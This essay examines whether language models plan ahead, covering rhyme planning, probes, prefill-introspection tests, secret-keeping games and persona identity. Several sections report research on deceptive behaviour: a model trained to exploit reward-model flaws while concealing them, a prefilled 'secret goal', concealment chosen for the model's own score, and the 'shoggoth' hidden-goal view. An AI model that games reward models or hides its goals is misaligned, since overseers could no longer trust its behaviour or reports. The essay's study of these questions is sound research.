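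### When does a model commit early?

Even within a single model, whether an answer can be read early depends on the type of question. Before GPT-OSS 20B reasons, probes can read its tool-use choices well, but not most of its yes-or-no answers. In Qwen3-8B, the final answer to an MMLU question is readable early, but the choice to speak or stay silent is not. Most likely, an early answer exists when the network can get from the prompt to that answer in one pass, by recalling a fact or detecting that no suitable tool is available. If the answer depends on intermediate results, the model usually has to write them down first.

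This would also explain why larger models seem to commit earlier on easy questions, since they can recall more. Differences between model families are harder to interpret. Scalena and colleagues found that family affected the settling point more than difficulty did, but they measured that point as a share of the whole text. A model that checks its work for longer will appear to settle earlier, even if it reaches its answer after the same number of tokens.

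Reasoning may overturn a model's early preference for an answer, so that preference is not yet a decision. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked about printing part of a list in Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 rose to 90%. The model's reasoning then identified the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. An answer that stays the same throughout is better evidence of a decision, but it may only mean that the reasoning turned up no reason to change it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a related gap in written calculations. Probes could read information about carried digits during the working, but the answer the model would give if stopped usually did not settle on the correct value until near the end. The paper recommends checking a probe against the model's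 own preferred answer, the persistence of that answer and the effect of interventions.

Repeated sampling is another way to check, as it was in the guessing games. If a model answers "yes" in 60% of runs and "no" in the rest, the hidden states before the reasoning can have fixed only the probability of each answer, and the tokens sampled during the reasoning must have determined which one it gave.

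A more direct experiment would steer the model only while it reads the prompt, then let it reason without steering. If the model argued for the answer it was steered toward and then gave that answer, the early state would have shaped both the reasoning and the answer, as backward planning requires. If the model reasoned its way back to its original answer, the early state would be only a bias. Neither the tool-use study nor the study of yes-or-no answers included this experiment.

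## Does planning make the output scripted from within?

Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of its couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the "rabbit" features helped shape the words that followed. An actor who speaks towards an existing ending is usually following a script, so this evidence against the strong improvisation claim may seem to show that the model writes a script internally and then recites it.

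That conclusion runs together four things that people can mean by "scripted":

- The full wording exists before the performance.
- The ending is settled, but the performer is free to choose how to reach it.
- The performer cannot depart from the script.
- Someone other than the performer wrote it.

A faithful performance of a printed play meets all four conditions, but the couplet does not fully meet any of them.

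The couplet had no fixed wording. The features at the line break represented single words, and when the researchers sampled repeatedly from the same hidden states there, they got many different lines. A model comes closest to fixed wording when it recites a memorised text that someone else wrote, such as a national anthem.

The idea that the ending is settled in advance fits better, because the model represented "rabbit" seven words before writing it. But "habit" was also a candidate, and many of the lines that the model wrote in full ended in "it" rather than either candidate. The ending was closest to settled when the researchers injected "green", but in that case they had chosen it themselves.

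Outside such experiments, the network computes its own target. It gets "rabbit" from the user's first line and from associations it learned in training, neither of which needs to contain the second line. Sometimes a person sets the target and the model works out how to reach it. When a user suggested the answer 4 to a cosine problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced steps that led to 4. Similarly, a developer can tell an assistant to end every reply with a question and leave the wording to the model.

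### How sampling diverts a plan

Models can depart from their plans, and sampling often makes them do so. Sampling uses only the next-token probabilities, so at ordinary temperatures it sometimes picks a word that suits a different ending. The model must then continue from that word. It cannot change its earlier states, because the keys and values from the line break stay in the cache, but later positions can use them differently. Attention may draw on the other candidate ending, or a new target may form at a later position.

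The figures for the couplet show how much the sampled words matter. Over whole lines, "habit" was more common than "rabbit", at 34% compared with 22%. Once the line read "His hunger was like a starving", "rabbit" had a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%, although the hidden states at the line break were the same. If both sets of figures used the same sampling settings, Bayes' rule shows how strongly this opening favours "rabbit":

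odds of "rabbit" over "habit" after the opening = odds before it × (probability of the opening in "rabbit" lines ÷ probability of the opening in "habit" lines)

4.3 = 0.65 × 6.6

The opening is thus between six and seven times as likely in lines that end in "rabbit" as in lines that end in "habit". This ratio would be the same whether the model wrote the opening because it already planned to end on "rabbit", or the opening came up by chance and then made "rabbit" the natural ending. The suppression experiment, in which the line became "a powerful habit", shows that the target word partly influenced the wording before it.

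A model can also keep to its plan after an unsuitable word. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best Qwen3 models sometimes still wrote the intended noun, even though the result was ungrammatical.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how an unexpected word affects a model's confidence. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a fixed text, added one possible next token, and compared the model's uncertainty before and after. The surprise of a token, S, is −log of the probability that the model gave it. The entropy, H, is the surprise to expect on average when sampling from the model. The change in entropy roughly followed a straight line:

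(new H − H) ÷ H ≈ a × (S − H) ÷ H + b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 1, a is 0.2 and b is −0.3. A token with a probability of 37% has a surprise of 1, as expected, and the entropy falls by 30%. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of 3, and the entropy rises by 10%. For the instruction-tuned model, b was strongly negative at the start of a reply to a user but near zero in web text. So at the start of a reply, an ordinary word makes the model more certain of what comes next, but a sufficiently unlikely word makes it less certain.

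Asvin G. and Lindsey also tried to divert the model from a whole topic. They wrote eight vague prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. The instruction-tuned model returned to the same topic much more often than the base model did. They interpret this as a commitment made before the first token, though that topic may just have been the most probable.

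They then began a reply to the vague prompt with the first few words of the model's own reply to a specific prompt, such as "Haggis is" from a prompt that asked about haggis. Over roughly the next 300 tokens, the instruction-tuned model was less certain of its words than when the same opening followed the specific prompt. The base model was more certain after the vague prompt. A conflict between the opening and a stored intention would explain the instruction-tuned model's lower certainty, but the difference could also arise because a request for haggis tells an instruction-following model more about what to write. A cleaner test would keep the vague prompt and compare an opening about the model's favourite food with an opening about another food.

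### Partly scripted or partly planned?

Such output is arguably partly scripted, because a model's representation of a later word can help cause an earlier one. Similarly, in a play, the last line exists before the actors begin, and earlier lines prepare for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "like a" partly because it already represented "rabbit", and Qwen3 14B wrote "an" partly because it already represented "accountant". Describing generation as a series of reactions to the preceding words would leave out this influence.

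Several findings count against calling the output scripted, some more than others. When a model considers several candidate endings, that shows only that the ending was open, and a novelist with two endings in mind is still planning. Sampling is a more serious objection, because it can select a word the model didn't plan at any point, and the model then has to continue from that word. The strongest objection is that the known plans are short. Apart from answers that a reasoning model can recall at once, researchers have mostly traced plans over a few words or a line of verse, so most of a long reply has no known plan.

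Early plans may also be short-lived. In their height-guessing experiment, Yan and colleagues also tried to predict guesses up to 58 places ahead, and the predictions weakened sharply with distance. They argue that this happens because a model's plans shift as its own text accumulates, which would mean that a long reply comes from a succession of plans. But the experiment had too few examples to establish this.

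"Partly planned" describes the evidence better than "partly scripted", because a script specifies what the performer will say, whereas the hidden states at the line break made a few endings more likely. The words sampled afterwards did much to determine which ending the line reached. This is compatible with the weak improvisation claim.

### Do human improvisers plan?

Writers on human improvisation seldom contrast it with planning, though comparing a model to an improviser may suggest that the model does not plan. The word "improvisation" comes from the Latin for "not foreseen". According to the *International Lexicon of Aesthetics*, improvising artists invent their project "to a certain degree" as they carry it out, and they can prepare by practising patterns of action beforehand.

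In his essay "Improvisation" (1976), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated improvising as part of ordinary intelligent action. A person in a conversation or a game keeps meeting situations that are partly new, and has to apply existing skills to them. In this sense, someone can improvise every sentence of an argument and still know what they want to prove.

Later philosophers link improvisation to aims more explicitly. Bertinetto (2015), in *'Mind the Gap'. L'improvvisazione come azione intenzionale*, argues that improvisation is fully intentional action. Krueger and Salice (2021) hold that everyday improvisation moves people towards their goals, and that its success depends on whether they reach them. The title of Hakli's (2021) chapter, *Improvisation as Online Planning*, describes improvising as a kind of planning.

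Musicians' accounts give this some support. For *Do improvisers intend?*, Bjerstedt (2024) interviewed 48 expert jazz improvisers. When they were aware of a musical idea, they said they conceived it at one time and played it at another. The interviews cannot show what happens when musicians are not aware of any idea, and people may be wrong about their own thinking.

Ordinary speech provides evidence that does not depend on such reports. Speakers start with something they want to express, and they need not plan the words in the order in which they say them. Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, give the example "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail". Many verbs could follow "to", but the words "through the mail" make "send" an obvious choice. They calculate how much the later words add:

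contribution of the later words = log P(word | earlier and later words) − log P(word | earlier words)

If "send" has a probability of 1% given the earlier words and 50% given the whole sentence (again with invented numbers), the contribution is log 50, or about 3.9. In natural speech, speakers tended to shorten a word when this figure was higher. Upadhye and Futrell also studied slips in which a speaker says one word in place of another. Words predictable from the earlier context were more likely to slip out by mistake, and words predictable from the later context were less likely to. Upadhye and Futrell connect the effect of later context with the speaker's goal.

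This measure is symmetric, so it cannot show whether a planned phrase led the speaker to the verb or the verb led to the phrase. The same difficulty arose with "rabbit" and the words before it. With a language model, researchers can suppress the representation of the later word and see what changes. In that respect, the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans is more direct than the evidence from recorded speech.

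The strong improvisation claim was therefore probably never true of human improvisers in general. They have no finished text, but they have aims and practised patterns, and at least sometimes they know what they will do next. A model that already represents "rabbit" as a possible later word can be improvising in the same sense. One difference is that a human performer can privately choose an ending that nothing said so far determines, while the guessing games showed that a model cannot keep such a choice unless it writes it down.

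### A word put into the model's mouth

Speakers who say the wrong word can often tell that they didn't intend it. If a model's plans work like intentions, the model might use them to distinguish its own words from words that someone else inserted. Lindsey (2026) tested this on a range of Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025.

The experiment relies on prefilling, in which a user writes the beginning of the assistant's reply. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, and models typically replied that it was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the conversation but added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence, before the prefilled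 word, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional.

The vector came from hidden states recorded when the model was about to talk about bread, so it resembles an intention to say the word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept reduced the denials more than injecting a random other concept did. Injecting the matching concept only after the prefilled word, while the model read the question about that word, did not have this effect. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and many of the other models showed a weaker one.

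Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word in its reply with predictions it computed and stored earlier. Because an assistant's predictions determine what it says, these stored predictions can serve as its prior intentions. A plan would then help to produce the words and later provide a standard for checking them.

However, the experiment does not separate remembering an intention from judging whether a word fits. The model had to say what came to mind when it read the sentence. If the injected vector made the sentence seem connected with bread, "bread" would be a sensible answer whether or not the model had planned to say it. The copying test does not rule this out, because a model can copy a sentence correctly while associating it with something else. Lindsey acknowledges that the model might be recalling an earlier prediction, working out afresh what it would have said, or doing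 something in between.

Asvin G. and Lindsey tried a version without artificial vectors. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer a prompt and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When they prefilled text on a specific topic after a vague prompt, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in five subject areas. They then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's message with those from a prompt that asked for that topic, such as "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas tested, a similar swap could make the model report a prefill when it had chosen the topic itself.

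The swap worked even when the researchers made it just before the model assessed its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report. But the new keys and values contain a different request as well as a different intention. A model that only checked whether the answer suited the question would give the same verdicts, since an essay on pizza is a strange reply to "Describe haggis". This explains less well how the model detected the original prefill, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". The model may have compared the text with a topic it had favoured, or it may have been unlikely to begin with the prefilled opening.

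A test with pictures found no sign of a stored intention. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B an image, asked for the main object, and prefilled its answer with either the right word or an unrelated one. The model accepted the right word 97% of the time and rejected the unrelated one 99% of the time. Injecting the unrelated concept beforehand led the model to accept that word in at most 1.3% of trials. The model probably checked the word against the picture. Lindsey's question about what came to mind had no single right answer to check against, so the two results are compatible, but the picture test suggests that models do not always rely on an earlier intention.

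Style is another clue to who wrote a passage. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models flagged inserted text as foreign, while a mismatch with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. A model may therefore recognise an insertion from its style, much as an editor would, without recalling any plan.

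Models' reports about injected concepts are also unreliable in their details. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection but not identify it, and often named a common concrete word such as "apple" instead. However, Lindsey's control with random words suggests that Opus 4.1's answers did depend on which concept was injected. Lindsey's experiment is good evidence that earlier hidden states can affect whether the model says it intended a word, but weaker evidence that the model remembers intending it.

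### Text that only looks planned

When Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional, it also invented a reason why the word had come to mind. An explanation made up afterwards can make an arbitrary word look deliberate, and a writer can make a whole story look deliberate in the same way.

*Better Fiction via Retcon Planning* (Gwern, 2026) proposes that language models use retcons deliberately in interactive fiction. A retcon, short for "retroactive continuity," changes a story's background so that earlier events take on a new meaning. The model would periodically discard its hidden background, keep only what the player has seen, and invent a new background that explains it. A cup dropped in an early scene could become a clue to a crime the model invents much later. The player would see foreshadowing, although the model had not planned the crime when the cup fell. Gwern warns that a mystery cannot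 keep changing its culprit once the player has examined the clues, so the text already shown limits what the model can reinterpret.

If sampling happened to produce "His hunger was like a starving", "rabbit" would complete the line neatly whether or not the model had represented that word at the line break. A reader of the finished couplet could not tell whether it had, so coherence alone is not evidence of a plan.

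The regeneration test, which hides the first line and the rhyming word, is more informative than a reader's impression. If a model wrote the rest of the second line without regard to the rhyme, those words would lead to the intended sound no more often than chance, even if the model later found an ending that fit them. This holds only if researchers include the lines that failed to rhyme. Lines that happen to lead towards the right sound are more likely to end in a good rhyme, so a sample of only successful couplets could suggest planning where there was none.

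## What does planning imply for the identity of the character?

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot never settles on a single role, just as it never settles on a secret object when it plays twenty questions. If so, the speaker of the tenth sentence is the same as the speaker of the first only because the later words fit the earlier ones. Internal plans seem to provide a stronger connection. When Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it began a line, that state helped to cause words it wrote later, much as a person's intention in the morning helps to cause what they do in the afternoon.

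### What lasts from one sentence to the next

Besides plans, three things could make a character the same from sentence to sentence: the model's weights, its internal representations of the character's traits, and the transcript.

| What persists | How long it lasts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Which of many possible characters is speaking |
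| Representations of traits | As long as the text keeps evoking them | Which of many conversations with that character this is |
| Transcript | Until the conversation ends or the software cuts it short | How the character will respond to something new |
| Local plans | Usually a few words, a line or an answer | Who is speaking |

The weights last longest, but they are not specific to one character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and he writes a lukewarm one. The same weights had to model both Linda's ignorance and David's ambition. Marks and colleagues propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many such characters, and that post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant.

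Trait representations are more specific. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found directions in the hidden states for traits such as sycophancy, and showed that adding these directions produces the matching behaviour. Lu and colleagues (2025), whom they also cite, studied a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. They found that some exchanges, such as emotional ones, moved models away from the Assistant's usual region during a conversation, and the models then behaved less like the Assistant.

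An assistant may have the same traits in millions of conversations at once, so the traits identify a type of character. The transcript distinguishes the assistant helping one user with a tax form from the one helping another with a poem.

### Plans as psychological connections

The argument that plans add something starts from Derek Parfit's account of personal identity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to the summary in *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026), two moments in a life have a direct psychological connection if, for example, a person at the later moment remembers the earlier one, still holds a belief from it, or carries out an intention formed then. Overlapping chains of such connections make a person psychologically continuous over a longer period, even if no single memory or intention spans all of it.

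A plan for a rhyme resembles an intention in that it forms first and is carried out later. If a character can have intentions at all, the character at the end of the "rabbit" line was carrying out a plan that began at the line break. The transcript alone does not provide this connection, because it did not yet contain the word "rabbit" at the line break.

Changing only the plan while holding the other three candidates fixed would show whether plans add anything to them. This is impossible in ordinary use, because the weights and the text so far determine every hidden state, including any plan. But experimenters can change the hidden states directly. When they injected "green" at the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a different line, even though the weights and the preceding text were the same. The plan therefore helps cause what the model writes, and reading the transcript would not reveal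 it. In a related experiment, an injected concept led Claude Opus 4.1 to accept someone else's word as its own, which suggests that such hidden causes may also affect which words a character claims.

The argument has limits, because the same intervention with "green" changed the line's ending without obviously changing the speaker. A pirate and a tax adviser could both plan to end a line with "rabbit" without becoming more alike. A plan to deceive the user or refuse a request would reveal more about the character, but the best evidence for planning concerns rhymes, articles and verbs.

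### Why plans add little to a character's identity

Known plans are also short. On Parfit's account, short connections can form a long chain only if they overlap. A rhyme plan ends with its line, and researchers have not shown that it overlaps with the next plan. Something else must connect one plan to the next.

Attention could do this, since it links each new position to every earlier one. These links resemble memories more than intentions. They far outnumber plans, and they would remain if every plan were removed.

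Sampling raises another difficulty, because the same plan can lead to several continuations. From one set of hidden states at the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote lines ending in "rabbit", "habit" and "it". If carrying out the plan made the later speaker the same character as the earlier one, the speaker of a "rabbit" line would qualify and the speaker of an "it" line might not. That is hard to believe, since the two lines differ only because of chance during sampling. Accounts of identity based on the transcript or the weights also face this problem, because a user who regenerates a reply gets two continuations of the same transcript from the same weights. Parfit held that one person cannot be identical with two later people, but that the psychological connections matter more than identity. On that view, each continuation can preserve what matters about the earlier character's survival.

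It is harder to show that a character persists when the hardware or model changes. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom Keeling and Street quote, argues that a persisting chatbot character is an illusion because different data centres may process successive steps of a conversation. He compares the transcript to medical notes passed between doctors, since a new doctor who reads the notes does not become the old one.

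Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of a model are more alike than two doctors. Given the same transcript, the second copy computes what the first would have computed. This applies to plans too. If a conversation moved to another copy at the line break, the new copy would recompute the "rabbit" features from the text.

If a different model took over a conversation, it would have the transcript but might not have the first model's plan. Keeling and Street think the character can continue even then. They imagine two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, one of them as a ruthless queen. That player leaves halfway through, and a language model takes over the part with the full transcript and a description of the queen. They argue that the queen is still the same character if the model can portray her beliefs and aims. Losing the plan for a half-finished rhyme would hardly change that.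 Plans may therefore connect moments in a character's existence, but a character does not seem to need them to persist.

### Can a character keep a secret?

If a model could choose something privately and stick to it, the character would have a lasting mental state that no reader could infer from the transcript. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, regard this ability as essential for a believable personality. They had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which option it had chosen. In almost every game, the reported choice changed at least once. GPT-4o's changed in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, even though it always picked the most probable token.

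Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' internal beliefs drift, but Shkolnikov argues that the models may not have held such beliefs in the first place. He uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made that choice. Runs with the same text so far share one state, so none of them can have made its own choice yet. Asking about the choice produces a new state, and the answer reflects that new state. When Shkolnikov repeated this kind of probing in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, the reported choice changed from turn to turn, much as Luo and colleagues had found. The changes almost disappeared when he first wrote a secret choice into the conversation.

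Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a similar point in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose the letters revealed so far fit both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The correct reply depends on the secret word, but a model given only the public conversation has the same probabilities for its reply whichever word is the secret, so it cannot always answer correctly in both cases.

The proof only covers secrets that can differ while the conversation stays the same. A shared state therefore rules out a choice made afresh in each run, but not one that is the same in every run. For example, a model that always picked "cat" after a particular opening could answer every question correctly, and a player who didn't know this would still have to guess.

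Huang and colleagues asked one version of GPT-4o to think of a number from one to ten, then asked whether it was thinking of a particular number. It said yes to seven in 60.5% of trials, to six in 20% and to eight in 12.5%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised the figure for seven to 89.5%. But the model's state before the question was the same at both temperatures, so the higher figure cannot mean that the model had committed to seven only at the lower temperature. How often a model gives an answer does not by itself show whether it is committed to that answer.

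A commitment should also govern the answers to other questions. A model committed to seven would deny that its number is six, say that it is odd and name seven when asked to reveal it. Researchers could test this in three steps:

1. Save the conversation just after the model says it has chosen, and regenerate its answer to "What did you choose?" many times.
2. In other copies of the same conversation, ask about every rival option and about properties such as whether the number is odd.
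3. Replace the hidden states from before the question with those from a conversation that favours another option, and see whether all the answers change together.

The first two steps would show that the model has a stable and coherent preference. The third is necessary because the model could work out its answer after reading each question and still give the same one every time. If the states before the question controlled all the answers, there would be good reason to call them a commitment, even if every run had the same one.

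Baldelli and colleagues ran part of this test on four open reasoning models. After four turns of Hangman, they asked for the secret word in one copy of the conversation and asked about five possible words in others. A game passed if the model confirmed the word it had revealed, rejected the other four and had not already given the word away. With ordinary chat software, which discards the model's private reasoning after each turn, only 2% to 12% of games passed. When the researchers kept that reasoning, 82% to 98% passed. When they gave the model a short private note that it rewrote every turn, 76% to 100% passed. A character can therefore keep a secret if the software preserves it as text.

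The transcript of a guessing game may not reveal that the model never chose a secret word. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose a noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 questions about it. A model lost only if it contradicted itself, and the simulated player sometimes asked trick questions, such as guessing a word that earlier answers had excluded. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradictions in 95.5% of games, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 91.2% and the cheaper Flash-Lite in 82.5%. Shanahan and colleagues' account predicts this kind of consistency, because a model can give consistent answers without having chosen a noun. The games were also short and the prompt listed every noun's attributes, which probably made contradictions easier to avoid.

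These results apply more to the secret object in a guessing game than to a model's personality. The prompt doesn't strongly favour any one object, whereas post-training makes a model favour one character in almost every conversation. The Assistant is therefore more like a number that a model always picks than an object it chooses anew in each game. The analogy between the secret object and the character fits base models best, and those are the models Shanahan and colleagues were describing.

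### The author's plan or the character's?

A novelist can plan for a character to be betrayed in chapter ten without the character knowing. Marks and colleagues apply this distinction between author and character to AI assistants. A model might treat a conversation as a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt. The Assistant would not intend to become corrupt, because the plan would belong to the story's implied author, or only to the narrative.

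The prompt for the "rabbit" couplet did not name a speaker, so the plan most naturally belongs to whatever poet the model was simulating. When a user asks the Assistant for a poem, the Assistant is the poet, and the plan can be the Assistant's. If the Assistant writes a story about a thief, a representation of a robbery later in the story could be the thief's plan, the Assistant's plan for the plot, or both.

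Interventions could help separate these cases. A plan would more plausibly belong to a character if it formed only when that character was speaking or acting, and changed when researchers steered the model's representation of the character's traits. The studies of rhyme and grammar did not test this.

There is also a question about whether the network itself could own a plan. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no agency of its own. Marks and colleagues are less sure and describe several possibilities:

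- On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and all goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the "router" view, post-training may add a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears. It could favour whichever character keeps users engaged, although none of the characters has that aim.
- On the "actor" view, another human-like character plays the Assistant and may distort the part.
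- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask.

Planned rhymes are compatible with all four possibilities. To simulate a competent poet, a network with no goals would have to compute how a line will end, and a network with hidden goals could compute the same thing.

Marks and colleagues report one result that is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the operating system view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a partly written user message, so it was not speaking as the Assistant. In the message, the user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference held across 50 variations, whereas the base model usually gave the two sides about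 equal probability.

The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other speakers. The model may also have learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues do not think the result decides between these explanations. The experiment measured only the next word, so it is not evidence of a plan.

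Shkolnikov tried to separate a character's aims from the model's. He told two models to simulate Alpha, a fictional trading system that had used inside information, and asked whether Alpha had received it. One rule determined how the answer affected Alpha's gains, and another determined how it affected the model's own score in the experiment. The score shifted the models' preference for concealment by about 6 percentage points in Gemma 4 and 11 in Qwen 3.6, compared with 1 and 3 for Alpha's gains. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory, because the models represented the rule about Alpha less reliably and the two stakes were not equivalent.

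Even a clear result would not have separated the network from the characters it produces. The prompt supplied the second aim too, and it addressed a participant who was playing Alpha. That participant could be the Assistant, in which case one character was playing another.

Keeling and Street would object to looking for the character inside the network. They argue that the user and the model create the character together, each keeping track of what the character believes and wants. They consider this character real because attributing beliefs and intentions to it predicts the conversation far better than tracking every computation could. They contrast it with Frodo Baggins on the printed page, whose actions the author has already fixed and who cannot respond to the reader. By that standard, if a model recited a complete internal script, its character would be a weaker candidate for having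 a mind than if the user could still change what happens.

Hidden plans don't fit this account well. Keeling and Street locate the character in a workspace that the user and the model share, but before the word "rabbit" appears, it is represented only inside the network. Someone who can read the hidden states can still apply their test. If they saw the features at the line break, they could predict the line's ending better by supposing that the poet was aiming for "rabbit". That would support attributing the plan to the character, even though the user could not have known about it.

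### A lasting goal and a passing plan

A model's statements about its goals are poor evidence of what those goals are. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, including private reasoning about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that post-training gave the model this goal. More likely, the model invented it to complete the sentence.

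Lindsey and colleagues studied the reverse case, a model that had a goal and concealed it. Another team had trained this model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. Its training texts described a fictional study of these flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to exploit other flaws that were described in the texts but not included in the further training, which suggests that it had a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of separate habits.

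Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 10 million features and found one that represented these flaws. The feature was active in all 100 short questions and statements they tested, each laid out as a conversation with an assistant. Without that layout, it was active in only one of the same 100, a request for a poem.

Researchers found several related features and tested their effects by suppressing them. The probability that the model would add a verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. In another test, after listing some law schools, the model told the user to call emergency services in 42% of its continuations and encouraged the user to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. A separate path produced most of the preference for chocolate, so part of the training had created a simple habit alongside the general goal.

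Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model had absorbed the goal into its Assistant character. This is the clearest evidence that something goal-like can stay with a character across conversations on unrelated subjects. But the comparison changed the layout of the text as well as the speaker, so the feature might respond to any dialogue in that format. Putting a different character in the same format would test this. The prompts were also very short, so they cannot show whether the feature would stay active throughout a long conversation. Because the other team had trained the goal in on purpose, the study does not show how often ordinary training produces such a goal.

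The goal is better described as a standing disposition than as a plan. A disposition has no single target and takes effect when an occasion arises, whereas a plan has a particular target, such as ending this line with "rabbit", and is finished when the model reaches or abandons it. The reward-model features were active even when the user had not asked for a poem, a recipe or legal information, and they combined with features for the topic to produce the matching behaviour. Similarly, a person can be honest without planning any particular truthful statement, even on a day with no opportunity to lie.

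Dispositions are better evidence than plans of which character is speaking, because they can differ between characters and recur in every conversation. Dispositions can also produce plans. If the model represented the extra verse while still writing the poem, and chose earlier words to prepare for it, the disposition would have produced a plan. Lindsey and colleagues traced the behaviour from the first word of the extra verse, "And", which shows what led the model to begin the verse but not how much earlier it had settled on adding it.

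Researchers could test this by suppressing the features only while the model reads the request. If the extra verse disappeared, it would have been determined by an early state, like a plan. If the features became active again at later positions and the verse still appeared, the behaviour would depend on a disposition that the model renews whenever it writes as the Assistant.
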